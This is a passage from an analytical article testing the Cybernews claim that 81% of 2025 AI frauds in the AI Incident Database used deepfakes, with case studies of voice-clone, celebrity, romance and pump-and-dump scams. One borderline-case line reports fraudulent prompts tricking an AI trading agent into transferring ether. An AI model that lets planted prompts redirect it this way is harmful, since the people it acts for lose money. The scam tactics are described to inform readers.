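# The Cybernews finding that 81% of AI fraud incidents in 2025 involved deepfakes

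## What did Cybernews count, and where did the records come from?

In January 2026 the computer security news site Cybernews published an analysis of harm linked to artificial intelligence in 2025. Its researchers found 346 incidents for the year in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reports about such harm, and classed 132 of them as fraud. In 107 of those 132 (81%), the fraudsters reportedly used a deepfake, which is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

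The 81% figure has been reported more widely than the counts behind it, 107 of 132 incidents. Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes*, for instance, credits Cybernews with the percentage but gives neither count. TechRound and Voice&Data both report the full set of counts. Neither mentions a published dataset or a method note, so the counts given here come from these two press accounts and not from Cybernews's own records. The two accounts agree on every figure and retell the same cases in the same order, which suggests that both worked from a single Cybernews text. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what Cybernews published, but it does not mean that anyone has repeated the count.

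### The publisher

Cybernews has its headquarters in Lithuania. Its newsroom is spread over four cities on two continents, according to *Cybernews implements defense in depth and ensures a positive reader experience*, a customer story by Cloudflare, which supplies the site's web security. Mediatech, founded in 2019, publishes Cybernews, Healthnews and creditnews and employs 292 people, according to its profile on the job board Work in Lithuania. The profile does not list an owner for mediatech.

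Cybernews publishes journalism alongside reviews of products that its readers might buy. *AI voice scam hits Italian bank for €95 million* (Zhadan, 2026) reports that fraudsters mimicked executives and a lawyer to take money from the bank Fideuram. The page has an advertising slot, and its menu links to "partner content" and to rankings of antivirus software, password managers, web hosts and VPNs (virtual private networks, paid services that hide a user's internet traffic). In November, the menu above *GoFundMe data breach exposes donors' personal details* (Okunytė, 2026) included Black Friday deals for two VPN brands. Publishers of such deals pages usually take a commission on sales, so Cybernews probably earns its money from some mix of advertising, sponsored articles and referrals.

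Cybernews's business gives it a commercial interest in readers' worry about online crime, so readers have reason to want its method disclosed. They have little reason to doubt the arithmetic, since the database is public and belongs to someone else.

### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its home page gives the database's purpose as "indexing the collective history of harms or near harms" from AI, so an event can qualify even if nobody lost money or was injured. Besides frauds, the editors have entered robotaxi collisions, false statements that an AI note-taker added to a patient's medical record, and faked nude images of school pupils. The database does not generally cover political satire, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), part of a series of summaries on the AIID's blog.

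The database groups reports into incidents. Each report is a single published text with its own number, and each incident has one or more reports. In September 2026, for example, report 7977 was added to the database under Incident 1697, which concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman. Most reports are journalism, but this one is a press release from a district attorney.

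Readers can propose reports through the site's "Submit" page, and the editors decide whether each one belongs to an incident already on file or needs a new one. The editors also look for reports themselves. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of May 2026 describes a good deal of work on incidents the database had missed, especially those reported in media outside the English-speaking world. Some entries therefore appear long after the event. For example, a Kansas television station's October 2022 story about a police lieutenant who tracked his wife entered the database in September 2026.

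The AI Incident Database's editors do not merge related reports consistently, which affects any count of incidents. Incident 1236 combines 28 reports about "Quantum AI" and related investment scams, which used deepfake endorsements and imitation news sites. But a purported deepfake of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest promoting a platform also called Quantum AI is listed separately as incident 1260. At least five entries added in a single quarter involve scams that impersonated Elon Musk. The editors may have good reasons to keep these separate, since the victims and countries differ, but the same family of scams can count as one incident or several depending on how they group the reports.

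The database's incident titles often include "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purported". These words can qualify the loss, the use of AI, or both. In the title of Incident 1306, which qualifies both, a Florida couple "reportedly" lost $45,000 to an "alleged" AI-generated impersonation of Musk. The title of Incident 1256 presents the losses of investors in Sweden as fact and hedges only on whether AI made the advertisements. The hedges fit the editors' method, since they work from published accounts rather than forensic tests of the recordings. In Atherton's words, "we rely on public narrations of high-visibility incidents".

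The hedge on AI matters more for the 81% figure than the other hedge does. A victim can usually document a bank transfer, but it is much harder to show that the voice on a phone call came from software, particularly if nobody recorded the call. An AIID entry about a deepfake therefore describes something that a victim, a reporter or an investigator took to be a deepfake, and it exists only because somebody published an account of it.

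### What the terms cover

An incident here is one AIID entry for one event or campaign, regardless of the number of victims. Incident 1256, which covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost a total of 500 million kronor, counts as one, and so does Incident 1306, which covers the two people in Florida.

Not all deepfakes involve money. Incident 1258 in the AI Incident Database concerns a purported imitation of a broadcast by RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, in which the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to have withdrawn from the race. A deepfake of a voice, made from recordings of the real speaker, is usually called a voice clone. In Incident 922, fraudsters targeted a game and coffee shop in Havre, Montana, with a voice-cloning scam.

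AI fraud is deception for money in which the deceivers reportedly used AI, with or without a deepfake. In Incident 1038 in the AI Incident Database, for example, scammers reportedly used ChatGPT and similar tools to write answers to identity checks at community colleges in California, posed as students and collected financial aid. As the database describes it, the scheme depended on written text and involved no fake face or voice.

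How Cybernews defined its own categories is less clear. TechRound describes the deepfake group as incidents with "fake audio, video or images", while Voice&Data describes it as "synthetic voice, video or image impersonation". TechRound's wording is broader. For example, it would cover Incident 1272, in which purportedly AI-generated videos of home intruders led to dozens of police call-outs in the Netherlands. Voice&Data's wording would not, because the intruders were invented and the videos impersonated no one. This ambiguity probably matters less for the frauds, because both accounts describe the 107 cases as criminals posing as people whom the victims trusted or recognised.

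### How the researchers sorted the entries

Few details of the method are known. Cybernews researchers examined every entry for 2025 and grouped them by type, according to TechRound. Voice&Data adds that the researchers identified the AI tool "where possible". Most entries named no tool, and ChatGPT was the most common in those that did.

Neither account gives the number of people who sorted the entries or states whether two people ever classified the same entry and compared results. It is also unclear whether the researchers read the underlying news reports or only the AIID's titles and summaries. These choices would make little difference in a plain case, such as a video of a finance minister recommending a bogus investment, but they could change how a case was classified if the victim only suspected that AI was involved.

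"2025" could also mean either the date the AIID gives an incident or the date editors added it, and the two can be far apart. Incident numbers roughly follow the order in which editors added the entries. Editors added 108 incidents between the beginning of November 2025 and the end of January 2026. In the list that Atherton published, 82 of these are dated 2025, 12 are dated earlier, 13 are dated January 2026 and one has no date.

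Cybernews probably counted incidents by the date they happened rather than the date they were entered in the AIID, although neither press account confirms this. Incident 922 appeared in the AIID's roundup for February and March 2025, and the editors had reached the 1320s by the turn of the year. They had therefore assigned about 400 new numbers in less than twelve months, noticeably more than the 346 incidents Cybernews counted.

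If so, whether a long-running scheme was counted depended on the single date the editors assigned to it. The California student-aid fraud, which ran from 2021 to 2025, is dated April 2025 and would be included. The Quantum AI entry, which has 28 reports, is dated 1 January 2020 and would be excluded, even though its entry number belongs to the batch that Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of November 2025 covers. It would also mean that the total for 2025 was still growing when Cybernews published. A researcher who repeated the count today would almost certainly find more than 346 incidents, and could find a somewhat different share of deepfakes among the frauds.

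### The counts

Both press accounts give the following figures; the percentages in the last column follow from them.

| Type of incident, 2025 | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 346 | 100% |
| Incidents with a deepfake | 179 | 52% |
| Fraud | 132 | 38% |
| Fraud with a deepfake | 107 | 31% |
| Violent or unsafe content | 37 | 11% |

The types overlap, so the rows do not add up to 346. The 179 deepfake incidents and the 132 frauds both include the 107 deepfake frauds. That leaves 72 deepfake incidents that were not fraud and 25 frauds without a deepfake. Deepfakes and fraud together account for 204 incidents (179 plus 132, minus the 107 counted in both), and the other 142 involve neither. It is unclear how many of the 37 cases of violent or unsafe content also involved deepfakes or fraud, but at least 105 incidents (142 minus 37) belong to none of the types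 in the table.

Some cases in the press accounts are easy to trace to the database. The Florida couple who lost $45,000 are Incident 1306. The British widow who lost about £500,000 to someone impersonating the American actor Jason Momoa is Incident 1285, whose title gives the loss as $600,000. A German copyright case that both outlets mention in connection with ChatGPT matches Incident 1278. These matches show that the examples came from real entries, but they do not test the totals.

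An MIT tracker that uses a language model to classify incidents in the same database provides a rough check on the totals. It attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images, close to the 52% that Cybernews assigned to deepfakes. The categories are not identical. For example, the weather map with invented town names in Incident 1332 could come from an image generator without being a deepfake of anyone.

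Atherton reached a similar conclusion from the entries. In the batch from November 2025 to January 2026, impersonation for profit was the largest and most repetitive group, as it had been in earlier roundups. Atherton, MIT and Cybernews all used the same database, so their agreement supports how the entries were sorted but doesn't show whether they resemble AI fraud in general.

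## What does the 81% measure, and how firm is it?

The 81% is a share of the 132 AI frauds recorded for 2025. Most ways of misreading the figure involve taking it as a share of some other total.

### What the shares rule out

Cybernews's counts give three different percentages for the same 107 incidents.

| Calculation | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 107 of 132 AI frauds | 81% | AI frauds that involved a deepfake |
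| 107 of 179 deepfake incidents | 60% | Deepfake incidents that were fraud |
| 107 of 346 incidents | 31% | Incidents of any kind that were deepfake fraud |

The 81% is a share of AI fraud incidents, and the most misleading way to read it is as a share of all fraud. The AIID covers only incidents linked to AI, so it excludes cases such as a cheque forged by hand or a phone scam carried out in an ordinary voice. The 81% therefore doesn't show how much fraud involves AI, which has to be estimated from police reports and surveys.

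Of the 179 deepfake incidents in this record, 107 (60%) were fraud, so the 81% is not the share of deepfakes that serve fraud. A likely example of a deepfake that was not fraud is Incident 1264, in which a US congressman's campaign allegedly made a fake video of Senator Jon Ossoff. Deepfake fraud also accounts for a minority of all recorded AI incidents, at 107 of 346 (31%).

Of the 132 frauds, 25 (19%) did not involve a deepfake, so "AI fraud" is a broader category than "deepfake fraud". These 25 may include Incident 954, about chatbots in romance scams on New Zealand dating apps, and Incident 1189, about scam websites that imitated the American retailer Joann Fabrics. Still, deepfakes are much more common in the frauds (81%) than in the other incidents on record (34%, or 72 of 214).

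Some of the coverage claims more than the counts support. Voice&Data describes the 107 frauds as "driven by" deepfake impersonation, but the count shows only that a deepfake was reportedly present. Some victims might have paid without it, and not every target paid. In Incident 1246, fraudsters allegedly imitated two executives of the Norwegian bank DNB in a live video meeting, but the bank recognised the attempt and stopped it. Compare the Cloud calls deepfakes the most common tool in "AI-facilitated financial fraud", but the finding covers only the incidents in one database.

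### Entries, victims and money

The number of victims varies widely between entries, so deepfakes could be involved in 81% of entries without accounting for 81% of victims. The Swedish investment advertisements (Incident 1256) had 5,000 victims. Incident 962, in Atherton's list for February and March 2025, concerns a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, that allegedly defrauded more than 6,000 people. Its title mentions "AI-driven scripts" but not deepfakes. If the incident involved no deepfakes, then deepfake frauds account for fewer than half of the victims in these two entries.

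However, the title may be misleading. *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million*, a study by the VPN company Surfshark, describes what appears to be the same scheme, with the same city, loss and number of victims. According to Surfshark, the fraudsters used deepfake celebrity endorsements as well as call-centre agents trained in AI-driven persuasion. By that account, all of the roughly 11,000 victims in the two entries suffered deepfake fraud.

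Voice&Data reports that deepfake fraud "accounted for the bulk of financial losses", but it gives no total losses for deepfake frauds or for the other 25. It and TechRound report losses for only three individual cases, all of them deepfake frauds, so their figures can't be used to compare deepfake losses with the rest.

The AIID's titles allow a crude test. In the lists that Atherton published for February 2025 to January 2026, five frauds dated 2025 have titles that state losses above $1 million:

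| Incident | Stated loss | Deepfake in the title? |
|---|---|---|
| 1256, Swedish investment advertisements | 500 million kronor (roughly $50 million) | Yes |
| 962, Tbilisi call centre | $35 million | No |
| 973, Canadian "grandparent" phone scam | $21 million | Yes (voice clone) |
| 1017, Spanish investment scam | €19 million ($20.9 million) | Yes |
| 1067, fake identities used on buyers of FTX claims | $5.6 million | No |

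Judging by these titles, deepfake frauds account for about 70% of the stated losses. The share rises to about 96% if the Tbilisi scheme counts as a deepfake fraud and falls to about half without the Swedish entry. Voice&Data's claim is therefore plausible, but it depends on a few very large schemes and how they are classified. Many entries also have no stated loss.

Two larger collections of deepfake incidents publish loss totals, but neither can show how those losses compare with losses from other AI fraud, because both cover only deepfakes. Surfshark puts losses from deepfake fraud at $410 million for the first half of 2025, counting only cases where an article clearly reported a loss. Resemble AI, which sells voice-generation and deepfake-detection software, gives $1.28 billion for the full year in *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report*. That total conflicts with the report's own figures of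 $74.9 million in corporate fraud and $1.34 billion in consumer fraud, which add up to about $1.41 billion. A single $700 million incident makes up more than half of the consumer losses.

### Ten borderline cases

The uncertainty in the 81% comes from how Cybernews classified the entries. It counted all 132 entries it classed as fraud, so a sampling margin of error does not apply. If they had been a random sample, the margin would be about seven percentage points either way.

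Two careful people might classify at least ten of the entries dated 2025 differently. One is the Tbilisi call centre. Three others involve websites that imitated an organisation rather than a person: Incident 991 (the US tax authority), Incident 1019 (a brokerage) and Incident 1189 (Joann Fabrics). In Incident 1018, people allegedly used an OpenAI model to make fake receipts and prescriptions, and in Incident 1161 an Airbnb host allegedly submitted AI-altered photographs with a false damage claim. Both involve fake images, which fits TechRound's description of the deepfake group, but neither involves the impersonation that Voice&Data describes.

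In Incident 1066, a Hong Kong syndicate allegedly used AI-generated composites of faces to open bank accounts. It is debatable whether such a composite is a deepfake of anyone.

For the remaining three, the doubt is whether they belong among the frauds:

- In Incident 1021, a job applicant used a deepfake to apply for a remote post at a security startup. This is deception, and a salary was at stake, but nobody had yet lost money.
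- In Incident 1187, Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT reportedly gave out a fraudulent telephone number for a cruise line. The fraudsters may not have used AI themselves.
- In Incident 1003, somebody used fraudulent prompts to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether. Here the AI system was the target of the trick.

Cybernews's decisions on these ten are unknown, so the calculation is hypothetical. The table shows the effect of each possible change if all ten entries move in the same direction.

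| Change | Deepfake frauds | AI frauds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 107 | 132 | 81% |
| Ten deepfake frauds had no deepfake after all | 97 | 132 | 73% |
| Ten of the other frauds did have one | 117 | 132 | 89% |
| Ten more incidents without a deepfake count as fraud | 107 | 142 | 75% |
| Ten frauds without a deepfake no longer count as fraud | 107 | 122 | 88% |
| Ten more deepfake incidents count as fraud | 117 | 142 | 82% |
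| Ten deepfake frauds no longer count as fraud | 97 | 122 | 80% |

The share could therefore range from 73% to 89%. Disputes about whether a deepfake was present affect it most. Disputes about whether a deepfake incident was fraud hardly affect it, because they change both the deepfake count and the total. In practice, some disagreements would raise the share and others would lower it, so they would partly cancel out. The share would fall below half only if at least 42 deepfake frauds were reclassified as having no deepfake. It is therefore much safer to say that most recorded AI frauds involved a reported deepfake than to say that 81% did.

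Allowing for ten disagreements among the 132 cases is reasonable by the standards of published work. Researchers often measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). When 81% of cases belong to one category, two coders would agree about 69% of the time by chance. Ten disagreements would therefore give a kappa of about 0.75, and four about 0.9.

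In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used two language models to classify incidents from the AIID and two other databases, and released their coding rules. The models agreed closely on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) but less closely on which organisation had deployed the AI system (0.66 to 0.84).

### Which incidents belong to 2025?

Whether an incident counts toward the 2025 total can depend on whether Cybernews used the date it happened or the date the AIID's editors added it. In November 2025, the editors added an Ottawa couple's loss to a fake Elon Musk investment, dated October 2023 (Incident 1276). In January 2026, they added deepfake influencers who promoted wellness products on TikTok, dated March 2025 (Incident 1359). A count by entry date would include only the first of these, while a count by event date would include only the second.

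Atherton's five lists make it possible to test whether the date of the event, the likelier basis for Cybernews's count, really gives a total near 346. The number of entries dated 2025 in each is:

- 62 in the list for February and March 2025
- 62 in the list for April and May, as far as Incident 1084
- 54 in the list for June and July
- 89 in the list for August to October
- 82 in the list for November 2025 to January 2026

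These add up to 349. The tally leaves out Incidents 1085 to 1090 and anything the editors added in January 2025, so the true number at the end of January 2026 was probably a little higher.

Cybernews published in January, so it would have missed some of the latest entries. The first entry with a 2026 date is Incident 1328, which probably marks the turn of the year. Seventeen entries from that number onwards are dated 2025, and without them the tally falls to 332. The missing entries from January 2025 and from Incidents 1085 to 1090 could easily supply the 14 needed to reach 346. Counting by event date therefore fits the total well, and Cybernews almost certainly counted that way.

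Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI by a Stanford University institute, gives a later count of 362 AIID incidents for 2025. That is 16 more than Cybernews found, which is close to the roughly 17 incidents dated 2025 that the editors added in January. The near match may be partly luck, but it suggests that Cybernews and Stanford counted the same thing a few weeks apart.

The total has kept growing since then. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes Stanford's series, warns that updates to the database also change the totals for past years. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page dates Incident 1535 to 2 July 2025, but the incident's number belongs to the batch that Atherton reports for May to July 2026.

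The choice of date affects the 81% much less than it affects the 346. Judging by their titles, about two dozen of the older incidents that editors added between February and December 2025 were frauds, and nearly all of those involved a deepfake. Including them would leave the share roughly the same. Three of the 17 late additions from January 2026 appear to be frauds, and all three involve deepfakes. Adding those gives 110 of 135, which is still 81%.

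Even the date of an incident can be uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for the date the harm began in each of 1,901 incidents from the three databases. For 865 (46%), they had to use the database's listed date instead. The Canadian phone scam in Incident 973 ran for several years, yet all $21 million of its losses count towards 2025.

### How other counts compare

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies some of the same material, using a language model to sort the AIID's entries. It attributes 57% of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. Cybernews's figures imply that 59% of incidents in 2025 (204 of 346) involved fraud, a deepfake or both. The two percentages are close, but they measure different things because MIT's group also includes cyberattacks without any fraud or deepfake.

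MIT's fraud category offers a more direct comparison. Across all years, the tracker puts 329 of 426 incidents with malicious actors (77%) under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". If that proportion held in 2025, the category would cover about 44% of the year's incidents, compared with the 38% that Cybernews classed as fraud. Some difference is to be expected, because targeted manipulation isn't always for money. In Incident 1141, for example, someone used a cloned voice of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to contact officials, apparently to get information or access to accounts.

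The MIT figures also come from a slightly different set of entries. If 426 incidents are 35% of the total, the MIT tracker had covered about 1,200 entries. The AIID reached that number in the autumn of 2025, so the tracker had probably not yet processed the last months of the year.

The MIT AI Risk Repository states that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article with the evidence has not yet been published, and the project describes the patterns as indicative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a related test, in which one language model classified incidents alongside human raters. That test covered injuries from automated vehicles and incidents with chatbots, so it is weak evidence about how well a model would recognise a deepfake fraud. MIT's published shares do not include the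 proportion of frauds that involved deepfakes, so they support the approximate size of Cybernews's fraud group but do not test the 81%.

Surfshark's results look harder to reconcile with Cybernews's. Surfshark counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025 alone, where Cybernews found 179 in the whole year. It classed 31% of deepfake incidents as fraud, where Cybernews's counts give 60%. (This 31% has nothing to do with the 31% in the first table above, which is the share of all AI incidents that were deepfake frauds.)

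Much of the gap comes from the sources. Surfshark combined the AIID with incidents collected by Resemble AI, and the AIID can have supplied only a minority of the 580. If half of the AIID's 179 deepfake incidents, about 90, fell in the first half of the year, and 60% of those were fraud, the fraud share among the other 490 would need to be about 26% to produce 31% overall. This reconstruction is rough because Surfshark's 31% appears to cover its whole dataset from 2017 onwards, although almost three-quarters of those incidents are from the first half of 2025.

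Resemble AI's figures for 2025 are close to that estimate. It counted 1,567 unique deepfake incidents, almost nine times as many as Cybernews found in the AIID, and classed 330 of them (21%) as corporate or consumer fraud. Another 311 involved sexual images of children or sexual images shared without consent. Resemble AI appears to collect many incidents that never become separate AIID entries, since 81% of its unique incidents were covered by a single outlet.

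The sources also define fraud differently, which widens the gap. Resemble AI has a separate category, "Brand & Reputation", for fake endorsements, impersonation and defamation. A fake video of a celebrity recommending a bogus investment could fall there, whereas Cybernews would presumably have counted it as fraud. Such videos are among the most common frauds in the AIID, so classifying them differently could move many incidents in or out of the fraud category. Surfshark counts fake investment endorsements as fraud, which may partly explain why its share is higher than Resemble AI's.

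Neither company's data can confirm or refute the 81%. Both companies started with deepfakes and counted how many were fraud, so their data should not include scams that used only AI-written text or a cloned website. Checking the 81% would require a second collection of AI frauds of every kind, including those without a deepfake.

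## How do the deepfake frauds in the record work?

Most of the deepfake frauds in the AI Incident Database are old frauds with a new way of faking an identity. The fraudsters pose as someone the victim trusts, give a reason to send money, and ask for more after the first payment. A deepfake can make the false identity more convincing, but they carry out most of the rest of the fraud through ordinary messages, phone calls and payment instructions. The strength of the evidence that a deepfake was used varies from case to case, and it is weak for one of the best-known frauds of 2025.

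Five entries dated 2025 illustrate the main forms.

| Form | Incident | Date in the AIID | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency call | 1217 | 9 July | $15,000 |
| Celebrity investment offer | 1306 | 15 December | Nearly $45,000 |
| Romance fraud | 1285 | 29 November | Over £500,000 |
| Mass advertising | 1256 | 24 October | About 500 million kronor, from at least 5,000 people |
| False doctor | 1314 | 2 December | About $200,000 |

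Only the family emergency call appears to be dated to the day of the fraud. The editors seem to have dated the others by a news report or, for the false doctor, by the day a fundraising page for the victim went up.

### The family emergency call

On Wednesday 9 July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard a young woman sobbing. The caller sounded like Brightwell's daughter and said she had been texting while driving, had hit a pregnant woman and had had her phone taken by the police. A man then came on the line, said he was the daughter's lawyer and asked for $15,000 in cash as bail. He warned Brightwell not to tell her bank what the money was for. She withdrew the cash, packed it in a box as instructed and gave it to a driver who came to the house. The date comes from the AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* page, and most of the other details come from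 a local television report, WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025).

The fraudsters then called again and told Brightwell that the unborn child had died, and that the family would agree not to sue if she paid another $30,000. Her grandson was on the phone with a family friend, who called Brightwell with her real daughter, still at work, on the line. Brightwell did not pay the second sum, but she had already lost the first.

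The voice mattered most at the start of the call. Brightwell told WFLA that she knew her daughter's cry and that nobody could have convinced her it was someone else. A man who did not need to imitate anyone's voice then gave the instructions. The secrecy, the cash and the courier are all features of the "grandparent scam", which predates voice cloning and involves a caller posing as a relative in trouble. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects victims' reports of online crime, received more than 195 complaints about such scams in the first nine months of 2023, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Grandparent Grifts* (2025). Losses came to nearly $2 million, or roughly $10,000 a complaint, so Brightwell's loss was not unusual for this type of scam.

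The evidence for a voice clone is that Brightwell recognized the voice as her daughter's. Her family believes the fraudsters copied it from videos on social media, but detectives had not publicly confirmed any use of AI, according to FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. Neither station mentions a recording of the call. A clone is plausible, but a frightened parent might also mistake a stranger's sobbing for her daughter's.

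The two reports also disagree about the phone number. WFLA says it looked like the daughter's, whereas FOX 13 says the call came from a different number, with the confiscated phone given as the reason. If the daughter's number did appear on the screen, a faked caller ID helped persuade the victim before anyone spoke.

In later cases of this form, the use of AI is also suspected but not confirmed. *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026) describes a San Francisco woman who lost about $5,000 in May 2026 to a caller who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter.

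### The celebrity investment offer

George Hendricks, 69, of Leesburg, Florida, commented in a Facebook group about a car giveaway by Elon Musk. Someone replied that he had won $100,000 and a new car, and asked him to continue on WhatsApp, according to News 6's *Elon Musk giveaway scheme steals $45,000 from Florida couple* (2025). There he received a personalised video in which a man he took for Musk promised to deliver the prize. The fraudsters asked for $7,500 in cash to ship the car, and Hendricks sent it.

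They next offered Hendricks an investment that would supposedly turn $10,000 into $120,000. When he expressed doubt, they sent a second video in which the fake Musk told him, "I'd never take advantage of you or your funds." Over hundreds of messages, Hendricks emptied bank accounts, maxed out his credit cards and sent nearly $37,000 more. He received neither the car nor the returns, and he went to the police.

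The fraudsters used deepfake videos at two points. The first video supported the story about the prize after Hendricks had already responded to an ordinary message. The second answered an objection from one particular victim, which makes sense only if videos take little effort to produce. Kieran Human of the security company ThreatLocker told News 6 that 30 to 60 seconds of a person speaking is enough material and that a fake takes minutes to make.

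The rest of the scheme was conventional. Charging a fee to release a prize is one of the oldest forms of fraud, and fraudsters have long asked victims for a small payment first and a larger "investment" later.

The evidence for a deepfake is stronger here than in the Brightwell case because Hendricks could keep the videos and show them to others. Human listed signs of a fake, such as a face that moves while the neck and body stay still, but News 6 does not report a forensic test of Hendricks's videos. A video in which Musk personally promises a stranger a car is still almost certainly fake, and the only real doubt is how someone made it.

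It is less clear that the fraud needed the videos. Complex's *Elon Musk-Impersonating Florida Man Allegedly Scams Woman Out of $250,000* describes a 74-year-old Texas woman who befriended a Musk impersonator on Facebook and exchanged messages with him for several months. He allegedly told her she could make $55 million from an investment. She reportedly lost more than five times as much as Hendricks.

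Impersonations of Musk are also common. In June, News 6 (2025) found almost 150 results for "Elon Musk" in a public scam tracker run by the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Among people who reported investment scams to the organisation in 2024, the median loss was around $5,000, about a ninth of what Hendricks lost.

### Romance fraud

The case of the British widow and the Jason Momoa impersonator is among the most widely reported deepfake frauds of 2025, but it has the weakest evidence that a deepfake was used.

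The earliest detailed account is a police warning of 2 October 2025 in Willingham Parish Council's *E-Cops Bulletin* (2025). A Cambridgeshire woman whose husband had died after 50 years of marriage joined celebrities' fan pages for company. An account posing as Jason Momoa messaged her. A romance developed, and the impostor sent a picture of a house in Hawaii that he claimed to be building for them. He said his money was tied up in film projects and asked her to help finish the house. She sent more than £500,000, including the proceeds from selling her home.

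Dave York, a fraud prevention officer with the Cambridgeshire force, said in the BBC's *'Romance scam' warning after widow loses £500k* that the woman was in her seventies and that the fraudsters had pursued her for about three years. She was left homeless and in debt. York thought organised criminals were responsible, and explained that such groups move money quickly through cryptocurrency, beyond the reach of local police.

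The British figure and the database's differ because of currency and rounding. IBTimes UK's *'Jason Momoa' Cons Widow Out of £500k* (2025) converts £500,000 to $662,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1285* gives $600,000 in its title and "more than $600,000" in its description. The description's wording matches Cryptopolitan's *British widow loses over $600k to AI-generated scam* (2025), one of the five reports in the entry. At the IBTimes UK rate, $600,000 would be only about £453,000, so the sterling figure is the better one to use.

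Neither the police warning nor the BBC's report mentions AI or video. Both describe fraudsters who kept up a false identity through messages, and the only image in either account is the picture of the house. The claim that AI was used appears in coverage from late November. LADbible's *British widow conned out of £500,000 by AI Jason Momoa* states that AI-generated videos convinced the widow, but names no source. Cryptopolitan attributes the videos to unnamed "reports". The database's editors wrote only that the scheme "allegedly" involved deepfake videos.

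The deepfake in Incident 1285 is best treated as unconfirmed. The accounts closest to the investigation describe a fraud that needed no AI, and the later accounts give no source for their claim that deepfake videos were used. The public warning may have left the videos out, and the police or the family may have told a newspaper about them later. If this case were not counted as a deepfake, the Cybernews figure would fall from 107 to 106 of 132 incidents, or about 80%.

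A woman whom the BBC calls Jane lost around £80,000 to another Jason Momoa impersonation scam. LADbible describes her as a victim of an "artificial version" of the actor, but her own account in the BBC's *'How I lost £80K to fake Jason Momoa Facebook scammers'* mentions no AI or video. The fraudsters moved her from Facebook to WhatsApp and introduced her to people posing as an agent, lawyers, bank staff and Momoa's daughter.

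The fraudsters first asked Jane to pay for flights, then for presents for the daughter, then for a marriage certificate that would supposedly help Momoa keep his house. After she had lost £18,000, she challenged them, and they promised to return the money if she sent more to release it. She went to the police only after the fraudsters posed as a police officer and then a courier, and said they were coming to her home.

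Other romance frauds are more clearly linked to deepfakes. LADbible reported that a woman in southern California lost more than $80,000 after she received deepfake videos of the television actor Steve Burton. The fraudster claimed that Burton had lost his home in the Los Angeles wildfires, and the woman paid with prepaid cards, cash and bitcoin. She also lost her own home, according to coverage collected on the OECD incident monitor's page *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonating Soap Star Causes Woman to Lose Life Savings* (2025).

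In a fraud of this kind, the victim never meets the other person and may reasonably ask for proof. A video helps the fraudster provide it, which would be hard with only photographs and text. The months of attention, the invented emergencies and the secrecy are the same with or without a video.

### Mass advertising

The Swedish case differs from the others in scale. Fraudsters impersonated well-known people in Swedish finance, including the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder, to promote shares on Facebook and other Meta platforms. The totals in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256* imply an average loss of about 100,000 kronor (roughly $10,500).

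The scheme was a "pump and dump". The organisers buy shares in a company, usually a small one whose price moves easily, then persuade other people to buy. This pushes the price up, and the organisers sell. The price then collapses and the later buyers lose money. Unlike Hendricks or the widow, these victims may never have sent money to the fraudsters, because they could have bought real shares through an ordinary broker.

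Reports of the Swedish case give little detail about what happened between the advertisement and the purchase, but regulators elsewhere have described the same kind of scheme. The FSMA, Belgium's financial regulator, says people there who clicked on an advertisement joined WhatsApp groups run by people posing as prominent economists or heads of investment firms. The impostors urged them to buy particular American shares and promoted fake apps for trading cryptocurrency. The Financial Markets Authority's *Pump and dump scam nets Kiwi investors* (2025) warns of a New Zealand version in which someone impersonating a business leader invites people into a fake investor chat group.

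In this form, fraudsters use the deepfake at the start, to attract people they have had no contact with. Once a victim has joined a chat group, the sales talk can proceed in text. Nordea, a Nordic bank, describes earlier advertisements that attracted people with a still photograph of a celebrity and a fake newspaper headline, and treats deepfake video as a refinement of that method.

Complaints from the people impersonated are good evidence that the impersonation took place. Sveriges Radio's *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025) reports that fraudsters deepfaked Mellqvist's identity and that he was frustrated by the damage to his reputation. He knows he never made the advertisements, though he can't necessarily tell which software the fraudsters used.

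The number of victims is harder to interpret. Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025) attributes the figures of 5,000 victims and half a billion kronor to Sweden's Financial Supervisory Authority. Sveriges Radio's *Small savers defrauded out of half a billion* (2025) gives the same figures for pump-and-dump scams on social media during the year and describes the method as "fake financial profiles". That phrase is a machine translation. In Swedish, a *finansprofil* is a well-known person in finance, so the phrase could mean imitated people, fake accounts or both.

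These reports don't show that all 5,000 victims saw a deepfake. Some may have followed a text post under Mellqvist's name and photograph, or a tip from another member of a chat group. The 5,000 is therefore better read as a count of people who lost money in a type of fraud that used deepfakes than as a count of people deceived by one. Swedes lost nearly 1.5 billion kronor to all investment fraud in 2025, according to the same regulator's figures in Placera, a Swedish investment site. If that total includes the pump-and-dump losses, they made up about a third of it.

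### The false doctor

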